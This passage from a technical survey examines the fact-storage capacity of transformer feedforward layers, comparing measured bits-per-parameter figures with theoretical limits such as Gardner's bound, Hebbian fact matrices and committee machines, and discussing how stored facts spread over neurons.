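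Higher powers can't raise capacity indefinitely, because a layer averages over only m neurons. The average is inexact, which adds noise to the scores with a variance proportional to F/(md). Once n is large enough, this noise matters more than the remaining overlaps, and the only way to reduce it is to increase m or d. The layer therefore works if md exceeds F by a factor that depends on the logarithm of F.

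That factor can be enormous. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) proves that F·(log F)¹² weights are enough to store F facts, which is (log F)¹¹ times the counting bound. For a million facts, (ln F)¹¹ is over three trillion. The theorem therefore shows how capacity grows but isn't useful for estimating the size of a real layer. Such factors can be artefacts of a proof. For a single matrix, Nichani and colleagues' guarantee contained (log F)⁴, but Barnfield and colleagues later proved an exact limit with only one logarithm.

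Nichani and colleagues also ran their single-matrix capacity test on trained feedforward layers. When every key had its own answer, the md needed to store F facts grew in proportion to F log F, as counting bits predicts. When all the facts shared 32 answers, md grew in proportion to F, because each fact took 5 bits to specify however many facts there were. But in a single matrix, 32 shared answers would limit the number of facts to a constant multiple of d.

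### Storing facts in attention instead

Nichani and colleagues proved that attention can also store facts. Their proof covers a one-block transformer that reads a subject and a relation hidden among meaningless tokens, in a task where no answer belongs to more than one relation.

Their attention-only design maps each subject to the sum of its answers, and each relation to the sum of the answers it allows. For example, Peru might contribute Lima, Spanish and the sol, while "capital" contributes Lima, Paris and Oslo. Lima is the only answer in both sums, so it scores about 2 and the others score at most about 1. When the block has a feedforward layer, attention can simply find the subject and the relation and add their vectors, and the feedforward layer maps this sum to the answer.

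In an experiment with 32 subjects and 32 relations, or 1,024 facts, models with fewer feedforward weights could still recall almost every fact if they had more attention weights. They only needed enough attention weights to find the subject and the relation. Across models of many shapes, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of weights.

### Short codes for the answers

A layer that had to reproduce every answer's vector exactly would need about d weights per fact. Argmax decoding requires only that the right answer score highest, so Dugan and colleagues can give each answer a short code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Most of the layer computes the code for a given key, and a final linear map expands it to d numbers. If the map is random, the right answer very probably still scores highest.

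Their simplest example is a gated layer that works as a look-up table. Each key has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros everywhere else. The gate turns the −1 into a zero, so only neuron i is active. This neuron has one adjustable weight for each possible j, and the −1 in the key selects the weight for j, so a single neuron can store d − 1 numbers.

With more general keys, many neurons are active at once, but the output still depends linearly on one of the layer's input matrices. Storing one number per key means solving F linear equations, which is possible for almost any keys if that matrix has at least F weights. Storing a code of about log F numbers per fact therefore takes on the order of F log F weights, which grows at the same rate as the counting bound.

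In tests, this construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the one by Nichani and colleagues, but about 20 times as many as trained layers. When Dugan and colleagues trained both parts of the construction, it needed only about 4 times as many as trained layers. Most of the gap therefore comes from the formulas for the weights, and little from the split into a code and a linear map.

### Any layer as a Hebbian memory

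Garcia and colleagues instead start from the hidden activations. Let φ(x) be the vector of m hidden activations for input x, so the layer's output is Vφ(x). For a set of inputs, they build a Hebbian matrix from the layer's own outputs by averaging the outer products of each output with its hidden activations. Since each output equals Vφ(x), this matrix equals VC, where C is the average outer product of the hidden activations with themselves. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives back V.

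Any feedforward layer is therefore a Hebbian memory whose keys are lists of hidden activations, with a correction for overlaps between the keys. ROME uses the same kind of correction when it edits a fact. The identity holds whenever C has an inverse, which requires at least m inputs. Like the key-value formula, it also holds for random weights. It is useful in practice because it reduces building a good memory to finding hidden activations that overlap as little as possible.

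Garcia and colleagues construct such a memory from a gated layer without a separate nonlinearity, V·(W₁x ⊙ W₂x). The entries of W₁ and W₂ are random, and V is a Hebbian sum of answers and hidden activations. On average, the overlap of two lists of hidden activations is then the square of the overlap of the original keys. For random keys and answers, they prove that the smallest decoding margin of any fact is at least

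1 − c·√(F log F/(md))

where c is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the rest is the worst cross-talk. Each of the other facts contributes cross-talk proportional to two small numbers: the overlap of its hidden activations with those of the key, about 1/√m, and the overlap between answers, about 1/√d. Adding F such contributions with random signs gives about √(F/(md)). The logarithm covers the unluckiest of the roughly F² pairs of a key and a wrong answer.

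The margin is positive once md exceeds c²·F log F, where F is the number of facts. The layer has W = 3md weights, so it stores on the order of W/log W facts. By the same formula, raising the guaranteed margin from zero to one half takes four times as many neurons. Garcia and colleagues also show that no other choice of m hidden features can reduce the cross-talk by more than logarithmic factors.

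The result is optimal in the number of weights but not quite in the number of bits. When Garcia and colleagues limit the precision of the weights, the proof requires about log d bits per weight, so the total number of bits exceeds the counting bound by a logarithmic factor.

### How far the recipes are from training

Garcia and colleagues compared the methods on layers with d between 64 and 128 and up to 16,384 facts, and searched for the smallest width at which a layer recalled every fact. Their best version replaces the random input weights with the solutions of two least-squares problems and corrects for the remaining overlaps. Compared with this version, the construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times more weights, while trained layers needed 6 to 10 times fewer. Trained layers are thus at least 60 times smaller than the earlier construction, although both partly follow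 the theory's predictions about growth.

In another experiment by Garcia and colleagues, a gated layer with d = 256 and 512 neurons learned almost perfectly who wrote each of 16,384 books. The layer has 393,216 weights, or 24 per fact. Each book had a different author, so this comes to a little over half a bit per weight. This is only a rough estimate of capacity. Garcia and colleagues did not look for the smallest layer that could store these facts, so the true capacity may be considerably higher.

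Keys and answers in real models tend to cluster, which increases cross-talk. Garcia and colleagues' general bound has separate penalties for clustered keys, clustered answers and cases where the two kinds of clustering reinforce each other. As a test, they used the inputs and outputs of a middle feedforward layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as keys and answers. The number of weights in their construction still grew roughly as F log F.

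### Noisy keys need a wide margin

A feedforward layer recalls a fact from an exact key as long as the margin is above zero. But in a transformer, the key comes from attention, which mixes in some information from other tokens. In the small matrix for Paris, Lima and Oslo, the key for Lima, (0, 1), decodes correctly with a margin of 0.04. If the key is instead (−0.1, 1), Peru scores 1.592 and Norway scores 1.6, so the layer wrongly returns Norway. A layer needs a wider margin if its output is more sensitive to small changes in its input.

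Garcia and colleagues tested this with a transformer that had to find one key among meaningless tokens and look up its value. They trained the attention layer first and then inserted feedforward layers of different widths, each trained to store 2,048 facts. The feedforward layer on its own reached perfect recall at a smaller width than the whole transformer needed to become accurate. The transformer became accurate only at widths where the smallest margin was well above zero. The noise from attention grew with the number of meaningless tokens.

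How a layer is trained affects its tolerance for noise. On the book task, a layer trained only to rank the right author first recalled every fact on its own, but the complete model using that layer reached only about 90% accuracy. Training the layer to reproduce the author's whole vector raised the model's accuracy to nearly 100%.

Dugan and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between capacity and ease of use. Rescaling clustered answer vectors so that they spread evenly in all directions made their constructed layers up to 32 times smaller. But it also made the layers more sensitive to their inputs, and transformers could retrieve a smaller share of the stored facts.

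Measuring a whole transformer can also overstate how many facts the feedforward layer stores, because attention may have memorised some of them. To rule this out, Garcia and colleagues trained attention around one feedforward layer, then swapped in another that stored different facts. Without the swap, transformers appeared to store 2 to 8 times as many facts for the same number of feedforward weights.

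### Fewer weights with more digits

The constructions that memorise N labels with only about √N weights, apart from logarithmic factors, seem to break the counting bound. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, build such a network. (ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero.)

The network first maps every input to a point on a line and divides the points into about √N groups of about √N each. For each group, it stores two very long numbers. The binary digits of one encode the labels in the group, and those of the other encode the positions of the points. Given an input, the network finds the two numbers for its group and reads their digits step by step. When a position matches the input, the network outputs the corresponding label. The network is only 12 neurons wide, but it needs about √N layers to read the digits.

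With a million yes-or-no labels in a thousand groups, each number that stores labels has a thousand binary digits, or about 300 decimal digits. A thousand such numbers contain a million bits, one for each label. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with N^(1−ε) weights needs about N^ε bits per weight to store N labels, for any ε up to one half, so the total remains about N bits. *Robust* versions of the network have the same trade-off. In one from *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), the part that stores the labels needs about √N bits per weight, while the parts that prepare the input need far fewer.

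A single feedforward layer could not use this trick even with unlimited precision, because the trick depends on depth. Vardi and colleagues show that a network with L layers needs about N/L weights, so the saving disappears when L is small. Nichani and colleagues add that training could not find such weights at realistic precision.

### More than two labels per weight

More exact results exist for shallow networks with one yes-or-no output. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) starts from Eric Baum's 1988 proof that N/d threshold neurons are enough to give N points in d dimensions any yes-or-no labels, as long as the points are in general position. Each neuron has d input weights, so the network can always store one label per weight.

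This is because the points with the rarer of the two labels, at most N/2 of them, can be divided into groups of d. A flat surface through each group misses all the other points, and two threshold neurons can mark out a thin slab around it, so the N/(2d) groups need N/d neurons. But the slabs may have to be extremely thin, which leaves almost no room for noisy inputs. Bubeck and colleagues show that 4N/d ReLU neurons can fit any real numbers instead of labels, but that constructions of this kind use much larger weights than necessary.

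Baum's theorem covers every possible labeling. The limit is higher for random labels, just as a single threshold unit can typically store two labels per weight. Physicists have calculated this higher limit for committee machines, two-layer networks in which K hidden neurons vote on one yes-or-no output. Training adjusts only the input weights. Each hidden neuron receives a separate share of the inputs in a tree-like machine and all of them in a fully connected one.

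With threshold neurons, capacity per weight grows without limit as K increases, but only as √(log K). Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.4. For smoother functions and ReLU, it levels off. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derive the limit for a wide, fully connected machine with nonlinearity g:

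α = 2·(⟨g′²⟩ − ⟨g′⟩²) / (⟨g²⟩ − ⟨g⟩² − ⟨g′⟩²)

Here g′ is the slope of g, and the angle brackets stand for averages over a normally distributed input. Leaving out both ⟨g′⟩² terms gives the limit for a tree-like machine. The formulas lead to these values:

| Nonlinearity | Labels per weight, tree-like | Labels per weight, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.93 | 5.50 |
| Square | 4.00 | 4.00 |
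| Error function (a smooth step) | 2.45 | 7.22 |

All of these exceed 2, which is the limit for one threshold unit, not for weights in general. At the optimum of the fully connected ReLU machine, the neurons' input weights, multiplied by their fixed output weights, add up to zero. This cancels the linear part of the network's output, which could store very little because it depends on only as many numbers as there are inputs. Without it, the neurons can divide the labels among themselves, which increases the machine's capacity.

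The higher figures are less certain than Gardner's 2. The replica calculation behind them assumes that the weight settings that work are arranged in a simple way, and a similar assumption once gave an impossible 1.27 for two-valued weights. Nishiyama and Ohzeki find that the good settings for ReLU already split into separate regions at about 0.9 labels per weight, where individual neurons take on distinct roles. If the regions split further, the true limit is probably below 5.5. For a tree-like machine with four ReLU neurons, *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) derives an upper bound of 3.11 labels per weight, close to the 2.93 predicted for very wide machines. *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks* (2019) notes that the capacity is always below 1 if the weights can only be +1 or −1, since each weight then holds only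 one bit.

None of these limits applies directly to a feedforward layer, which has d outputs that share the same hidden neurons. Half of a plain layer's weights are in its second matrix, where committee machines have almost no weights. The correct answer also has to score higher than thousands of alternatives instead of falling on the right side of a single threshold. That requirement lowers the limit for linear memories from 2 bits per weight to 0.72, but how much it lowers the limit for a ReLU layer is unknown.

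## Comparing the measurements with the limits

Nobody has derived an exact limit for a trained feedforward layer, let alone for a whole transformer, so we have to compare the measured figures with limits for simpler memories. The measurements come out higher than most of these limits. No network can exceed a limit that really applies to it, so the conditions behind the figures must differ:

| Memory | Type of weight | What must be right | Form of each answer | Weights counted | Bits per weight |
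|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network, Hebbian rule | Whole numbers | All but about 1.5% of units | Dense pattern | All connections, in both directions | 0.14 |
| Threshold units, best weights | Unlimited precision | Every label | Independent yes-or-no labels, even odds | All | 2 |
| Threshold units, best two-valued weights | +1 or −1 | Every label | Independent yes-or-no labels, even odds | All | 0.83 |
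| Threshold units, best weights | Unlimited precision | Every label | Independent labels, "yes" extremely rare | All | 0.72 |
| Willshaw's on-off memory | 0 or 1 | Any given pattern | Very sparse pattern | All | 0.69 |
| Willshaw's on-off memory | 0 or 1 | All patterns at once | Very sparse pattern | All | 0.23 |
| Fact matrix, Hebbian rule | Unlimited precision | Every fact | One of many answers, by argmax | The matrix only | 0.18 |
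| Fact matrix, best weights | Unlimited precision | Every fact | One of many answers, by argmax | The matrix only | 0.72 |
| Transformers, biographies | 16-bit | Partial credit | Several tokens | All, with the embeddings in use | 2 to 2.3 |
| Transformers, random triples (six largest sets) | 16-bit | Every fact | One token | All, with embeddings | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Transformers, random strings | 16-bit | Partial credit | A sequence of tokens | All, with embeddings | 3.51 |
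| Transformers, random strings | 32-bit | Partial credit | A sequence of tokens | All, with embeddings | 3.83 |

The limits apply to very large memories, and some change noticeably at realistic sizes. The on-off memory stores 0.54 bits per weight with 1,024 units. The conjectured formula gives between 0.91 and 0.99 bits per weight for the best fact matrix at the widths that language models use.

### Where the conditions differ

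The limits for the fact matrix assume fixed vectors for keys and answers. Training a transformer also adjusts these vectors, which can raise capacity far above those limits. An extreme case is a memory with two-dimensional vectors and no matrix. We place 1,000 answers at equal distances around a circle and point each key's vector at its answer. Argmax decoding then gets every fact right. With one key per answer, each fact takes up four numbers and contains about 10 bits, so the memory stores 2.5 bits per number. With a million answers it would store 5 bits per number, and only the precision of the numbers limits how high this can go.

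The experiment with random triples comes closest to this case, because every entity has its own vector. Trainable embeddings help much less when many facts share a vector. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a task in which two numbers from 1 to 512 determine a third, giving 262,144 facts of 9 bits each. When all its weights were trainable, a small transformer learned 80% of the facts and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. When only the embeddings were trainable, it learned 5% and stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. In the biographies, people's names share tokens and the embedding table is mostly small, so trainable embeddings probably matter little there.

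The biography figure also includes information about which names occur in the data, whereas a fact matrix is given its keys. Names account for 23% of the information in a set of 10,000 people and 8% in a set of 10 million. Counting only the attributes would therefore lower a ratio of 2 to between 1.55 and 1.85. This may overcorrect, since a model that didn't have to learn the names could store more attributes instead.

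Partial credit also raises the measured figures, but only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter with partial credit and learned their data almost perfectly up to 1.8 bits, which is 10% less. Requiring every fact to be right makes a much larger difference for the Hebbian fact matrix, whose capacity falls by a factor of four in Barnfield and colleagues' analysis.

An answer of several tokens is a series of smaller choices, for which Gardner's formula allows more bits per weight. This raises the limit from 0.72 bits per weight to somewhere below 2. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity a single token, so the higher limit does not apply to their experiment, yet they still measured about 2 bits.

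Many of the limits assume weights of unlimited precision, which makes them slightly too high for 16-bit networks. Nichani and colleagues prove that a Hebbian fact matrix still works if the number of bits per weight grows only like log d. Their proof covers the worst case, in which all the rounding errors push a score in the same direction, and its formula gives about 30 bits per weight for 20,000 facts and d = 4,096. In practice fewer bits are usually enough because rounding errors mostly cancel, and rounding transformers to 8 bits had almost no effect on their capacity.

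Attention weights can also store facts, so dividing the total number of stored facts by the number of feedforward weights would overstate how much those weights hold, by a factor of 2 to 8 in Garcia and colleagues' experiments. The weakest feedforward constructions seemed to gain the most from attention, which suggests that attention made up for what those layers could not store.

Imperfect training has the opposite effect. It can lower the measured capacity, because the limits for the best weights assume weights that training may never find. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that an attempt to reproduce the 2-bit figure with questions about single facts reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter.

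We can correct the biography figure for two of these differences by requiring nearly perfect recall and leaving out the names. This gives 1.4 to 1.7 bits per parameter, still more than the 0.9 to 1.0 bits for a fact matrix of realistic size. Multi-token answers, trainable keys and the nonlinear layers could each explain part of the remaining gap, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

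### Does Gardner's limit explain the 2?

Gardner's limit of 2 bits per parameter is not a good explanation for why transformers also store 2. Her limit assumes fixed inputs and independent yes-or-no outputs, while a language model picks one answer from thousands. The limit for a single layer that picks one answer from thousands is 0.72 bits per parameter, or about 1 at realistic widths. If a single-layer limit governed transformers, we would expect it to be this one.

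Even for yes-or-no labels, Cover's limit of 2 labels per weight depends on how the layer represents its outputs. A language model has a separate output vector for each possible answer. With only two answers, the difference between the two vectors decides the outcome, so half of the weights are redundant and the limit falls to 1 label per weight.

The measurements also do not vary as Gardner's formula predicts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with ID numbers changed the number of options for each part of an answer from 10 to 10,000. Gardner's limit falls by a third between coding levels of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, from 1.84 to 1.23 bits, but the models' peak capacity stayed at 2 bits or above in every setting. The comparison is rough because each part could consist of several tokens, but it provides no evidence that the form of the output sets the limit.

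Some measurements also exceed 2 bits per parameter. The task with pairs of numbers gave 2.9, and random strings gave over 3.5. Weak training could explain figures below 2, but these higher figures would be impossible if Gardner's limit applied.

Ziming Liu, in *Memory 2* (2026), looked for the simplest network that stores as much as a transformer. Each example paired ten random numbers with a random label from ten options. A linear model stored about 1 bit per parameter, while a network with two layers of weights and a nonlinearity between them stored about 2.4. Liu concludes that a linear model cannot explain figures such as 2, 2.4 or 3.6 bits per parameter, but leaves open why the two-layer network stores 2.4.

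Capacity also depended on the nonlinearity. Networks stored more with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, or with the square of ReLU than with ReLU. They stored even more with a rapidly oscillating sine function, although training became unstable when the oscillation was too fast. These networks were tiny, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But if capacity depends on the nonlinearity, Gardner's limit for a single threshold unit can't determine it.

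Giorlandino and colleagues also contrast factual recall, where all the keys compete for the same answers, with the independent labels in Gardner's problem.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) comes closer to linking Gardner's work with language models. It generalises her definition of capacity to memories in which the number of patterns grows at other rates. One version, based on the logarithm of the number of patterns, coincides with Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably. The paper suggests this helps explain why small language models are so capable. However, because the generalised definition allows different growth rates, it does not single out 2 bits per parameter.

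The match is more than a coincidence only if every kind of weight matrix in a transformer acts like a set of threshold units close to their limit. Each matrix's inputs must also behave as if they were fixed, and later layers must read its outputs as independent bits. Even then, a feedforward layer with a frozen first matrix averages only 1 bit per weight across its two matrices, so the first matrix would have to contribute as much as the second.

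Capacity would also have to change as Gardner's theory predicts. Models trained with two-valued weights should store about 0.83 bits per weight. If noisy keys forced each unit to keep a margin of 0.5, capacity should fall to about 0.96 bits per weight. The existing test with 4-bit weights cannot show whether these predictions hold, because Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights only after training. Without such results, coincidence is the better explanation.

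### Does 3.6 break a bound?

Storing 3.6 bits per parameter does not contradict Gardner's limit of 2, because that limit does not apply to networks with several layers.

In 2016, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo's *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* had already reported values well above 2 on a task modelled on Gardner's. The task used recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. Each input was a random string of zeros and ones, and the network had to return its randomly assigned label, 0 or 1, a few steps later.

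An automatic search adjusted both the training settings and the number of labels, b, to store as much information as possible. If a network gets a fraction p of the labels right, the stored information is

b · [1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)]

A network that gets 90% of its labels right is thus credited with only 0.53 bits per label. In the best runs, the number of bits credited was very close to the number of labels, so the networks must have learned almost all of the labels. Partial credit therefore explains little of the result.

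Capacity ranged from 3 to 6 bits per parameter across six designs and several depths, and averaged about 5 in the larger networks. Running the networks for more time steps raised capacity, but each added step raised it less. Looping the layers of a transformer did not raise capacity in the biography experiments. The search was unusually thorough, with hundreds to thousands of training runs for most combinations of task, design and size.

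These networks had the same kind of output as Gardner's threshold unit and stored more than twice her limit. The calculations for committee machines also predict more than 2 labels per weight, although the highest predictions are uncertain. The limit of 0.72 does not apply to transformers either, because it assumes a single matrix and fixed keys.

With unlimited precision, a deep network has no fixed limit in bits per weight, since about √N weights with many bits each can store N labels. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that transformers can also store N labels with about √N weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that a transformer needs at least on the order of √N weights to be able to produce every possible set of N yes-or-no labels.

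For a multilayer network with 16-bit weights, the applicable limit is the counting bound of 16 bits per weight. Stored random strings use 22% of that limit. With 32-bit weights, they use 12% of the corresponding limit.

The counting bound is slightly too high because different sets of weights can produce the same network. For example, reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change what the layer computes. A feedforward layer with 2,048 hidden neurons has 2,048! possible orders, which wastes about 19,600 bits. That is less than 0.01 bits for each of the layer's 2.1 million weights, so correcting for this hardly lowers the bound.

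Other bounds for multilayer networks do not help much here. One uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a network can label in every possible way. Collins and colleagues point out that the known bound for recurrent networks grows in proportion to the number of time steps, while measured capacity soon levels off. *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks* (Friedland and Krell, 2017) derives two limits for networks of perceptrons. One is for fitting almost any data perfectly, and the other is the point at which training has a 50% chance of failing on a given function. Transformers do not consist of perceptrons, so neither limit rules out 3.6 bits.

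Leaving the embedding table out of the weight count can make a network falsely appear to break a bound. In Basareh and colleagues' fit, the number of weights outside the table grows like (log N)², where N is the number of facts. If the fit continued to hold, a model with a billion facts would have about 27,000 such weights, fewer than √N, which is about 32,000. At still larger sizes, the model would seem to need far fewer weights than Kajitsuka and Sato's minimum. But at a billion facts, the embedding table would have more than 15 billion trained weights.

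### Which comparisons are fair

Theory and experiment agree that stored information grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The counting bound, the theorem for the fact matrix and the best constructions of feedforward layers all give this growth. Experiments show it for sets of 10,000 to 10 million biographies, and in recurrent networks over several orders of magnitude in size. For random triples, the ratio of stored information to weights varies by only 7% while the number of facts grows 32-fold.

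This agreement depends on scaling a network's dimensions together. Liu widened a network with three layers of weights but kept its inputs and outputs at ten numbers. The stored information grew in proportion to the width, while the number of weights grew with the square of the width. Transformers usually avoid this problem because wider models also have longer vectors.

The constants can be compared only when the conditions match. They do for a single matrix with fixed keys, where the capacity of trained matrices extrapolates to the proved limit. It is also fair to compare a whole transformer with the counting bound, but this shows only that models don't use most of their numerical precision. Comparing 2 or 3.6 bits with the figures for the Hopfield network, the on-off memory or Gardner's threshold units doesn't fairly test how efficiently transformers store facts.

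A fair test of feedforward layers would use fixed keys and argmax decoding to find the smallest layer that recalls every fact. It would also need an exact limit for nonlinear layers, which does not exist yet. Liu's 2.4 bits came from a standalone feedforward network, but with only ten possible labels and partial credit. Garcia and colleagues' layer for book authors stored a little over half a bit per weight with 16,384 possible answers, but a smaller layer might have done as well. In the biography models, feedforward weights would have to hold roughly 1.85 to 3 bits each. About 2 bits per feedforward weight is therefore a reasonable working figure, but could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

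## How stored facts are spread over neurons

At about 2 bits per feedforward weight, a layer stores far more facts than it has neurons, so facts have to share neurons. But we can't tell from the density alone how many neurons each fact depends on, which could be three or three thousand. Experiments on individual neurons narrow the range, although few of them measure this number directly.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

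A feedforward layer can be called sparse because few neurons are active on any one input, because each fact depends on few neurons, or because each neuron helps store few facts. Papers often use "sparse" for all three properties, but a layer can have one without the others.

Suppose a layer with 1,000 neurons stores 10,000 facts, and each fact depends on 20 neurons, meaning that the model's answer gets worse if we remove them. That makes 200,000 links between facts and neurons, so the average neuron helps store 200 facts. When the model recalls a fact, 300 neurons might be active, because most of them respond to grammar or the general topic.

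If each of F facts depends on s neurons, the average neuron in a layer of m neurons contributes to F·s/m facts. The number of active neurons is only an upper bound on s, because a ReLU neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the output, so removing it can't change the answer.

Shared neurons don't prove that a layer is tightly packed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can respond to several features even when the features don't overlap. If one feature adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons and another adds (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are at right angles, so there is no cross-talk, and the pair holds only two features. To show that each neuron serves thousands of facts, we have to count bits.

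### Counting facts per neuron

Take a plain layer with d = 4,096 and m = 16,384. It has about 134 million weights, or 8,192 per neuron. If every neuron stored one fact worth 8 bits (an answer from 256 equally likely options), the layer would hold 8 bits per 8,192 weights, or about 0.001 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 268 million bits, or 33.6 million such facts. That is about 2,000 facts for every neuron, and the number each neuron serves grows with the number of neurons per fact:

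| Neurons per fact | Facts served by the average neuron | Share of all facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.006% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 205,000 | 0.6% |
| All 16,384 | 33.6 million | 100% |

The calculation assumes that the layer stores as many bits per weight as the model does on average. Using the biography models' range of 1.85 to 3 bits per feedforward weight instead would change the estimate from 2,000 to between 1,900 and 3,100.

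A larger uncertainty is how much of its capacity an ordinary model uses to store facts. Lu and colleagues estimated that real facts from Wikidata take 67 weights each, which would give each neuron in this layer about 120 facts. The density would have to be about 2,000 times lower than in the biography models for each neuron to hold only one fact. Even if 2 bits per parameter is 100 times too high for facts in an ordinary model, each neuron would still hold 20 facts.

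The idea that each fact has its own neuron also fits poorly with how capacity grows. Doubling d and m gives a layer four times as many weights but only twice as many neurons, so with one fact per neuron it could store only twice as many facts. In experiments, however, the number of stored facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Garcia and colleagues likewise object that capacity grows too slowly in models that store facts in individual neurons.

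The measured density is therefore too high for a model to store most facts in one dedicated neuron each. A model could still reserve neurons for a few very common facts, but each reserved neuron would take up space that could hold about 2,000 other facts.

### Few neurons or many?

Sparse and dense codes can both be efficient, so the storage density doesn't determine how many neurons a fact uses. Dugan and colleagues' look-up table activates one neuron per key, Willshaw's on-off memory works best with about log₂ n active units, and the Hebbian layer by Garcia and colleagues spreads every fact over nearly all its neurons.

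A rough calculation shows how such different codes can do equally well. Let every key activate a random set of s neurons, each with an activation of 1, and let the second matrix store the answers by the Hebbian rule. The right answer then scores s. Another fact interferes only if its key shares an active neuron with the key we present. This happens with a probability of about s²/m, as long as s is well below √m (128 in this layer). About F·s²/m facts therefore interfere, and each shifts a wrong answer's score up or down by roughly 1/√d. Because the signs are random, the shifts add up to about

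√(F·s²/(md)) = s·√(F/(md))

Dividing the cross-talk by the right answer's score cancels s, because using more neurons per fact increases both by the same factor. The result still holds for denser codes if we subtract the average activity from each neuron, as Tsodyks and Feigelman did for sparse patterns. Garcia and colleagues' formula for the decoding margin contains the same ratio, √(F/(md)), apart from a logarithm.

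With 33.6 million facts, the ratio would be 0.71. That is too high for the Hebbian rule for any value of s, because the strongest of the many wrong answers would score higher than the right one. Trained layers store more facts than this rule allows, and the calculation doesn't show whether s also cancels for them.

A fact survives damage better when it is spread over more neurons. Removing one of 100 equally important neurons takes away 1% of the signal, while removing the only neuron takes away all of it. Silencing a fact's knowledge neurons left most of the right answer's probability in place, which suggests that other neurons also contribute.

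### How many neurons are active

In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. Some newer models have far fewer active neurons. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two models that use the square of ReLU, which outputs exact zeros. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has 8 billion weights, 92.7% of hidden activations were zero on average. In a small transformer with 162 million weights, about half the activations were zero at the start of training, quickly rising to 82%.

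Models can apparently manage with even fewer active neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion weights with 5,632 neurons per layer, of which 911 (16%) were active on average. Adding a mild penalty on the size of the activations during training cut this to fewer than 30. The average score on seven tests of reasoning and common sense hardly changed, from 46.4% to 46.2%. Scores began to suffer only when fewer than about 0.5% of the neurons (28 in this model) were active.

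Most current models use smooth activation functions that rarely output an exact zero, so their sparsity is measured by how many activations can be set to zero with little loss in performance. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, zeroed the smallest activations and looked for the largest share they could remove while a model kept 99% of its performance. This share tended to rise with model size across the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen families. It also varied a lot between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, it averaged 68% and ranged from 51% to 83%.

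At one position in the text, a fact can depend only on the neurons active there, and may depend on far fewer. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, about 1,200 would be active based on the Nemotron figure, and fewer than 90 based on the penalised model's figure. If 1,200 neurons were active for each of 33.6 million facts, the average neuron would be active for about 2.4 million facts, but removing it might affect only a small fraction of them.

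The average number of active neurons may also be misleading for facts. In the penalised model, Cetin and colleagues found that some tokens activated more than ten times as many neurons as the layer's average. Fragments of web addresses activated the fewest, while specific words such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. A model is more likely to look up facts at words like these. Activity also peaked in the early-middle layers, which they link to earlier evidence that models retrieve knowledge there. However, their tests did not measure how many facts the model had stored, so they do not show whether the penalty reduced factual capacity.

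### The neurons behind athletes' sports

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, the model gave the right sport a probability above one half.

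They first reduced the model to the parts it needs to recall an athlete's sport. The first two layers combine the tokens of a name such as "Michael Jordan". The next five feedforward layers turn the combined name into a vector from which a single linear map can extract the sport. This simplified circuit still gave the correct sport for about 85% of the athletes.

The five layers have roughly 50,000 neurons, while the sports of 1,500 athletes contain at most 2,400 bits. There are enough neurons to give each athlete a separate one, so the counting argument cannot rule out any way of storing this small set of facts, and only tests on the neurons themselves could.

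Even in the simplest scheme the team considered, several athletes would share each neuron. The neuron would recognise their full names directly from the tokens, then add all the facts the model stores about them. Each athlete would have several such neurons, and only the facts about that athlete would add up across them.

If this were true, the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The Google DeepMind team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average over all the athletes. They compared how each replacement changed the probabilities of the nine correct answers. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one exception was that the effects on Jordan's NBA draft year and the year he played in the Olympics were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years. Different facts about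 one person seem to depend on largely different neurons.

The five layers also depend on one another. Cutting the connections between them made recall worse, which should not happen if every neuron works directly from the tokens. The team measured how much more strongly neurons respond to a full name than their separate responses to the first name and surname would predict. In the median case, the neurons that feed the readout directly produced only about 23% of this extra response themselves. Earlier neurons had already computed the rest, so recalling a single fact involves neurons in several layers.

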